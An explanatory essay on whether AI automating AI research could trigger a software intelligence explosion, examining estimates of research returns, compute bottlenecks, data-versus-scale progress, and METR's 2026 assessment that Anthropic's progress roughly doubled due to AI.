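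One observation narrowed that range a lot, but it can't show whether the model is right. The more elaborate method also offers little protection against the error in the chess example. In computer vision, it gives 1.44, nearly the same as the 1.45 from simple division.

### How fast progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues' figure of a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half comes from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. The calculation ignores limits on computing power and data, and proceeds as follows:

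1. They average the central estimates for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The ratio, r, is 1.39.
2. The growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, as long.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A must double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. They round this up to nine.
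4. They take 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, from recent estimates of how fast training efficiency is improving.
5. The nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software is about 500 times better, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

When r is below 1, the same calculation gives doubling times that get longer. With the values for chess, λ − β is −0.08, so each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months in both cases.

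| Doubling | Length with r = 1.39 | Total time | Length with r = 0.82 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 11 months | 5.1 months | 14 months |
| 6th | 1.2 months | 15 months | 6.0 months | 31 months |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17 months | 7.2 months | 52 months |

The slowdown is mild because the two exponents for chess are small and close together. If λ stayed at 1.40 but r were 0.73, the lower bound of Ho and Whitfill's interval for computer vision, each doubling would take 44% longer than the last, and the nine doublings would take about 22 years.

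The least reliable number in the 17-month calculation is λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which would require extra researchers to make one another more productive instead of getting in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and explain that the data are too poor to estimate the exponents separately, but they hope the ratio is still about right. Even a good estimate of the ratio wouldn't be enough to determine how fast progress accelerates, because that depends on the difference between the exponents.

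If λ were 0.8 and r were still 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 28 months. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25 for software, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. With those values, the tenfold speed-up would take more than six years and require software to become about three trillion times better. Software might well reach its limits before then. So people who agree that r is between 1.2 and 1.4 could still expect either an explosion within two years or a slow acceleration that never gets very far.

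The 17-month calculation also starts from today's pace of progress, with no sudden jump when AI takes over the research. If automation made progress eight times faster at the outset, as in Forethought's median estimate, every doubling in the table would take an eighth as long.

### Errors that could raise or lower r

Counts of papers and authors are poor measures of research effort, because many people who train models at AI companies publish little and because ideas cross from one field to another. The transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections" that came largely from computer vision. Leaving out some work doesn't bias the estimate of r if that work grew as fast as the work counted. But a new field grows quickly from a small base, so a narrow count can exaggerate the growth in effort and make the estimate too low. Ho and Whitfill think this could apply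 to estimates based on AI companies alone, because the companies' staff and computing power have probably grown faster than those of universities. If universities contributed much of the progress, the true r is higher than those estimates.

Software progress is just as hard to define. The estimates for AI use training efficiency, but running efficiency more directly affects the size of an automated workforce. Chan and colleagues suggest that more capable systems could add more to research effort than the standard model assumes, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Most estimates also leave out post-training and scaffolding, which would make the true r higher than estimated.

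The rapid growth in chips is the main reason to think the estimates are too high. Researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and could look for methods that only worked on larger machines. The same researchers would achieve less with a fixed stock of chips.

Forethought tried to correct for most of these problems one at a time. It started from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, which it considered the best available.

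| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Add improvements from post-training | 4 |
| Hold experiment compute constant | 3 |
| Hold the scale of hardware constant | 1.7 |
| Allow for software getting closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Some evidence supports two of the larger steps. Forethought estimated the value of more capable researchers by considering how many doublings of the workforce would be worth as much as one doubling of training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Forethought chose 2. For the scale of hardware, it used an OpenAI study of image recognition that measured progress towards a fixed level of performance. Efficiency doubled every 16 months in that study, compared with every nine months in Epoch AI's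 estimate.

The other steps are closer to guesses. The final figure is near the first one only because large corrections in opposite directions cancel out. Forethought's method would give about 0.6 without the step for more capable researchers, and about 2.1 without the step for the scale of hardware. Its stated range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects current knowledge better than its median does.

### An estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power

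Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort directly, using figures from OpenAI for 2022–2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software quality roughly tripled. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill guessed that about 67% of the research budget went on computing power. They used that share as its weight, on the theory that a company spends money on each input in proportion to how much it contributes. Weighting staff by the remaining 33%, we get

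r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate of r is close to Cunningham and colleagues' and lower than those based on publication counts. It avoids counting publications, but it leaves out the outside research that OpenAI used and assumes that software improved at a constant rate. It is also very sensitive to the rate of software progress used. Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months implies that software improves more than sixfold a year, which would raise r to about 1.6.

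A larger problem is that this r applies when labour and computing power both grow. After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, only labour grows. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which extra labour can partly make up for the missing experiments. In that case, r must be multiplied by labour's share of research, which is about one third. This lowers the OpenAI estimate to about 0.3, the estimates from papers to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the top of the interval for language models from 3.21 to only 1.07.

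Making the same correction to Chan and colleagues' example would reverse its conclusion. Each doubling would take about 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time. Forethought also accounts for fixed experiment compute, but reduces r by only a quarter. If it had reduced r by two thirds, its final estimate of r would be about 0.5.

The published estimates don't establish whether ideas get harder to find too quickly for an explosion. Before correcting for a fixed supply of chips, most of them are around 1 or somewhat higher. Whether they stay there after the correction depends mostly on how much progress research labour can make without more experiments, which can't be inferred from these growth rates.

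### Why past growth may be a poor guide

Economists developed the standard model for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. The estimates for AI come from a period of much faster growth, but full automation would still be far outside the range they cover. In Forethought's scenario, research labour rises 900-fold in a single step, equivalent to more than six years of annual tripling. Nobody has observed how λ changes over such a jump, but limits on parallel work are a reason to expect it to fall.

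An automated research workforce could become more intelligent as well as larger. In the past, research effort grew mainly because companies and universities hired more people of roughly the same ability.

Ho and Whitfill note that accounting for intelligence could raise or lower r. It would be higher if a small gain in intelligence made researchers much more productive. It could be lower if A measured how intelligent AI systems are instead of how efficiently developers can train them, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

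Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for steady software progress so far is quite weak, and that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might have sped it up. The estimate assumes steady progress, and as the chess example showed, a changing rate can throw it off by a factor of three.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. They propose three kinds:

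- **Separating algorithms from data.** Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to see how much of the progress comes from each. If most of it comes from better data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, although AI systems might also be able to improve the data.
- **Varying computing power.** A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how many useful innovations they produced. This would show directly how much progress depends on experiments.
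- **Testing whether small results carry over.** Researchers could check how often an improvement found in a small training run also works in a large one. If it usually does, automated researchers could make progress with cheap experiments.

The last kind would be the most expensive, because the final test requires a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which few organisations can afford. The random trial is cheaper but would still disrupt a company's work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing the human researchers in such trials with AI systems. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would address the question that past growth rates leave open, because researchers and chips nearly always increased together.

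## Whether computing power would hold automated research back

AI researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. Reasoning helps them choose ideas, design experiments and interpret results, but it can't yet replace the experiments. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Experiments also take up most of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

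Fully automating research would add a vast amount of thinking but no chips. How much this would help depends on whether thinking and experiments are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if researchers can run fewer experiments by thinking harder, for example by predicting which ideas will fail. They are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, just as extra astronomers add little when they all have to share one telescope.

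### When research output has a ceiling

Economists represent the two cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ here measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute, whereas in Tadepalli's model it measured how easily one research task can replace another. Labour and compute are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

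Suppose that K and L both start at 1, with equal weights, and AI then multiplies labour by 1,000. If σ is 0.5, output is

F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2.0

The labour term has almost disappeared, and the compute term alone keeps output from ever exceeding 2. If σ is 2, the labour term grows instead:

F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266

The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level, with compute fixed.

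| σ | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what this means for the software loop once AI can replace human researchers. In the notation of the standard model, progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating under these conditions:

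- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the model without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's share of research must be above 1. With a share of one third, r has to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would let human researchers cause an explosion without help from AI. So a σ below 1 practically rules out self-sustaining acceleration in their model, but a large burst of progress is still possible. With σ at 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research output tenfold, which could compress several years of progress into one before ideas became too hard to find.

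### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They collected data on DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies' response gives a clue to σ. If w is the wage and p is the price of computing power, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will choose

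ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant

When computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, the company uses about σ percent more of it per researcher. As the price falls, the company therefore spends a growing share of its research budget on computing power if σ is above 1, and a shrinking share if σ is below 1.

This method gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips quite easily.

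Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about leading models as those models grow. They replaced experiment compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its leading models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

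A hypothetical example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth of its former level while leading models come to need a hundred times as much of it, so a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much as before. Suppose also that a company has been spending a growing share of its budget on computing power. If the relevant input is raw computing power, the company bought far more of it as it became cheaper, which suggests that computing power and research labour are substitutes. If the relevant input is full-scale experiments, the company spent more on them as they became more expensive because it couldn't manage without them, which suggests that experiments and research labour are complements.

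The data are also too poor to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, though the two sources may define research and training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over the decade. The assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of full-scale experiments constant. That estimate then depends entirely on changes in the companies' headcounts, which include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly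 wrong.

They tried several variations and describe the results as qualitatively similar. This is true of the estimates based on full-scale experiments, which all stayed close to zero or below it. The others are less stable. With data from 2020 onwards, σ was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell below 1, to 0.89. A σ of 0.89 is a mild limit, because with equal weights it caps output at about 300 times its starting level. But it shows that even the optimistic estimate doesn't establish that the inputs are substitutes.

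By September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, were calling the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues take a similar view. They think a software explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers may learn little about much larger models from small experiments, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and more research might improve their methods.

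### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Some sceptics take their value of σ from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7, which would limit AI progress to about six times its current speed, however many researchers AI supplied. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which came out before Whitfill and Wu's estimates, that figures like this make the limit much too low.

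Davidson argues that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies typically varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Studies that cover longer periods tend to find a higher σ, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Factories may need decades to reorganise, but he thinks fast automated researchers could do it in days or weeks.

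He also objects that the scarce input is experiments, not computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Each doubling of A would then double both labour and experiments, so research output would double too, whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration would again be r above 1.

That argument fails if the experiments have to be close in size to the company's largest training runs, because greater efficiency doesn't let the company run more experiments of that size on its chips. Davidson replies that progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. This is good evidence against an extreme version of the bottleneck, but weaker evidence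 about individual companies, which have greatly increased their spending and might have kept running as many large experiments as before.

Davidson also argues that a company with unlimited thought could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise all its software. After discussing these possibilities with AI researchers, he concluded that a maximum speed below 10 times today's was implausible and that one below 30 times was somewhat implausible. He therefore put σ between about 0.83 and 1.

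Davidson derives σ from the maximum speed by assuming that labour and compute have equal weights. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of OpenAI's research spending at about two thirds. With that weight, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of about 8 instead of 32, which is below the level that Davidson considers implausible. He could keep a ceiling of 30 by raising σ to about 0.89, but this means that his σ only restates his judgement about the maximum speed, which nobody has tested.

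He gives roughly the most weight to the argument that a developer needs only one route to better AI that uses little computing power. Better scaffolding, extrapolation from small experiments, or a stream of new data might be enough. This makes a complete standstill less likely. However, a route that needs few experiments can also run out of improvements quickly, as Ord expects of scaffolding.

*TasteVal* (2026) offers some direct evidence that thought can replace experiments. It tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, and expresses their scores as multiples of computing power. Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 scored higher the more it thought. In the most demanding of four settings, it was not allowed to sit idle between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The result doesn't show how far the gains would continue. Thinking also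 uses chips, so a company with a fixed stock of them must run fewer experiments or fewer AI researchers if it wants those researchers to think more.

Davidson expects a shortage of computing power to matter little early in an explosion and perhaps a great deal later. The table above supports this only roughly, because a σ of 0.83 already gives a third of the output of a σ of 1 when labour has grown a thousandfold, and about a fortieth when it has grown a millionfold. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

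### Progress that came from data and scale

Computing power could also limit software progress if some innovations help more in larger training runs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A tenfold yearly gain implies that DeepSeek-V3's software was about a million times better than that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to explain, because the two models' designs are not very different. He suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, or from a few innovations that became more valuable as training runs grew.

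The argument about data draws on Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages, but now filter heavily and add text written by other models. Better data can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Such gains help developers reproduce an existing ability with less compute, but do much less to extend what the best models can do.

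Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the argument. They trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, in many combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods by a factor of 3.7.

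The other research still matters. Many changes to model design have let developers train much larger models without training breaking down, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure. Small models may also gain more from careful filtering than large ones, because they have less room for useless material. Patel and Han also warn that most of their datasets were selected from the same scrape of the web, so filtering will eventually stop helping.

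If data matters most, that could either help or hinder an explosion. Automated researchers could test many ways of choosing data with small training runs, which would suit a company with plenty of labour and few spare chips. But choosing data better can't supply information that no dataset contains. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating.

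The best evidence on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older ones to measure each improvement's contribution. Most of the improvements made the use of computing power less than 2 times as efficient, and together they made it less than 10 times as efficient. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

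Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the type of language model that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It needed about an eighth of the computing power an LSTM needed to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. They extended this trend to the typical size of training runs for notable models in 2023, which was well below the largest, and combined it with their other results.

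| Source of progress | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements, equally useful at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on the size of the training run and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run about a million times smaller, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total could be only 20-fold. Much of the apparent progress from new discoveries may therefore have come from two old ones, whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. If so, estimates of r that attribute all the progress to research effort are too high.

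Progress on a fixed stock of chips need not be as slow as it was at small scale, because leading companies already have enormous numbers of chips. If researchers in 2012 had had the computing power of 2023, inventing the transformer would have brought them the whole 352-fold gain at once. But with a fixed stock, old inventions would stop growing in value, so automated researchers would have to keep finding new ones, and the most valuable might look unremarkable in small experiments.

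The 352-fold figure is also very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude in computing power. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in data, and their study covers only the period before reasoning models. Ho notes that AI improved over the year before he wrote even though training compute hardly grew. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

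These doubts matter because forecasts depend heavily on the rate of software progress. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest.

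Ho thinks that faster software progress makes an explosion more likely and that dependence on scale makes it less likely. Overall, he leans towards thinking that computing power would strongly limit automated research. Even so, he disagrees with Davidson much less about the odds than about the mechanism. He gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year, which is within Davidson's range.

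### The experiment that would decide it

Ho and Whitfill proposed a trial in which a company gives research teams random amounts of computing power. The trial could measure σ if the company also varied labour. The results would be far more informative if AI systems supplied the labour, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, because a company can multiply AI labour a hundredfold but can hardly do that with people. The table shows what the production function predicts with equal weights and the same computing power.

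| σ | Output with twice the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 |

A trial that only doubled labour would need very precise measurements to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 2. With a hundredfold increase in labour, even a noisy measurement could distinguish them. Other teams would receive more computing power with the same labour, which would show how much weight to give each input.

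The company would also have to limit some teams to small experiments and then test every team's best ideas on a much larger model. This part would resolve the contradiction in Whitfill and Wu's results. If ideas from small experiments worked just as well at large scale, raw computing power would be the right input to count. If most of them failed, the number of large experiments would matter more, and extra AI researchers would soon have little to do.

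Such a trial would measure ordinary improvements much better than rare ones. An invention as important as the transformer might not appear even in a hundred trials, and the teams would have only a few weeks to find new ways of working with so much labour. Companies may already have some of the evidence, such as the analysis of bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

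## What has been measured so far

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI speeds up AI research. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, at Anthropic's invitation, METR's staff interviewed researchers and studied internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, and forecasts for future models. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

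METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

### The benchmark scores

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure is based partly on three unreleased models, whose training runs ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

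Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased internal models continue the steeper climb on the chart. With only the public models, someone could argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

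METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, with different benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave roughly the same answer. But Rodriguez reports an objection from Toby Ord that these checks may not address. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, with 5 of those points due to the bigger run, the continuing pace would be 14 points a year. That is 1.4 times the old pace, the same ratio Ord arrives at.

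METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because computing power can grow steadily over several years while individual training runs grow in jumps. His figure lies outside METR's confidence interval, which only describes how well the scores fit a trend, but within the wider range of 1.3 to 3 that METR considers plausible overall. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

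Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller relative to other companies' models than relative to its own earlier models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did. If it was catching up, some of the gain may have come from methods already known elsewhere, and the acceleration would tell us less about how fast the whole field can move. Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

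### METR's reasons for doubting its own figure

METR lists reasons why the true acceleration could be smaller. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and the index favours tasks whose answers a computer can check. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. If a normal pace were 20% faster than the pace in those years, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

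uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, also gives three reasons why the acceleration could be larger: some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, further automation may add to the speed-up, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work. The last may have happened in mathematics, where benchmark scores have not accelerated much, yet AI has started to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

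The concern about checkable tasks has some support from outside Anthropic. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these subjects, and their answers can be checked automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, in which models work without external tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure of detecting one. So progress may have sped up a lot in the skills that are easiest to train and much less elsewhere.

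The easily trained skills could be enough for the software loop at first, because much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. But if choosing what to investigate is one of the skills that lag, a doubling on the index would overstate how close AI is to taking over the research.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without it. AI therefore makes progress

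2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast

which matches the figure that the AI Futures Project used when it moved its forecasts earlier. The same share gives about 1.2 if the overall acceleration is only 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3.

METR reached the 80% partly by eliminating other explanations. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think any of them explains why it has lasted. Researchers also described specific ways AI helped. One said the company was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

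Rodriguez adds that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This timing is weaker evidence that AI caused it than it seems, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If so, AI's share would have grown during 2026 as the other causes faded and the models improved.

METR also looked for obstacles that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant ones in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute. Its view of the obstacles changed several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

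Even if the finding is right, it does not settle whether a software intelligence explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic's supply of computing power is still growing, and a company that keeps receiving chips may never reach the limit it would hit if deliveries stopped.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the removed material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

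Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the acceleration would help competitors speed up too. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, although it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

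According to METR, much of the redacted evidence supports several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. Most of the people who worked on the project hold the view "about twice as fast", but others still disagree. Because the evidence is both hidden and ambiguous, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

That judgement is somewhat more credible because METR started out sceptical. It had reasoned that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power, so some other input would have to increase remarkably. The redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously.

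METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the report that its models wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged and made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speedup had reached a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private August numbers.

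The public statement was consistent with that number, but would have been equally consistent with 1.1. METR said the report "overall understates" the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically unimportant because the uncertainty is far larger, but Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger precautions at a doubling.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works out their speedup in three steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

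She starts by dividing AI progress into software and training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra progress. Let s be software's share of progress before the acceleration. To make overall progress m times as fast, software progress must become

1 + (m − 1)/s

times as fast. With m at 2, this is 3 if software used to supply half of all progress and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3. She widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

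Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour, and AI does not directly supply more chips to run them. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

This step depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. The table shows the labour uplift under several alternative assumptions, all with progress rising in proportion to research output.

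| Labour and experiments | Uplift for 2 times the software pace | Uplift for 3 times the software pace |
|---|---|---|
| Labour has a weight of 0.55, σ = 1 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Equal weights, σ = 1 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.83 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Labour has a weight of one third, σ = 1 | 8 | 27 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.5 | no uplift is enough | no uplift is enough |

The weight of 0.55 comes from Ryan Greenblatt, and one third is roughly Ho and Whitfill's estimate of labour's share of OpenAI's research spending. In the last row, a σ of 0.5 caps research output at twice its starting level. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, either σ or labour's weight is higher than in that row. This is some evidence against a very tight limit from computing power, though AI may also have reduced the computing power each experiment needs, which would loosen the limit without changing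 σ.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When software progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. Growth in human staff and chips was already enough to sustain the old pace, so the AI uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new one. She thinks the uplift may need to be about 10 after several months of faster progress.

As an invented example, suppose staff and experiment compute both triple every year, so research effort triples too. In the standard model, keeping software progress at twice its old pace requires effort to grow ninefold a year. Hiring and new chips provide a factor of three, so AI has to provide another factor of three. Because labour has only half the weight in research effort, AI's uplift to labour must grow ninefold a year. If the uplift starts at 4, it reaches 10 after five months.

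If software progress were three times as fast, the top of Cotra's range, the same calculation would have the uplift start at 9, grow 81-fold a year and pass 50 within five months. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything like that. So a tenfold uplift fits an acceleration at the lower end of her range, or one that AI has driven for only a very short time. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

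A tenfold uplift in this sense also means more than ten times the staff. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with everything they do sped up equally. Extra staff would duplicate one another's work, so with λ at 0.8, a company would need about 18 times as many people to get the same effect. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have been enough.

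### What researchers report about themselves

Anthropic's staff give a figure close to Cotra's. In informal Slack polls, people who used the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5.

Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. The low effort is the more serious problem for the comparison with Cotra. The difference between individual and company gains doesn't count against that comparison, because her tenfold figure is for labour and not for the company as a whole.

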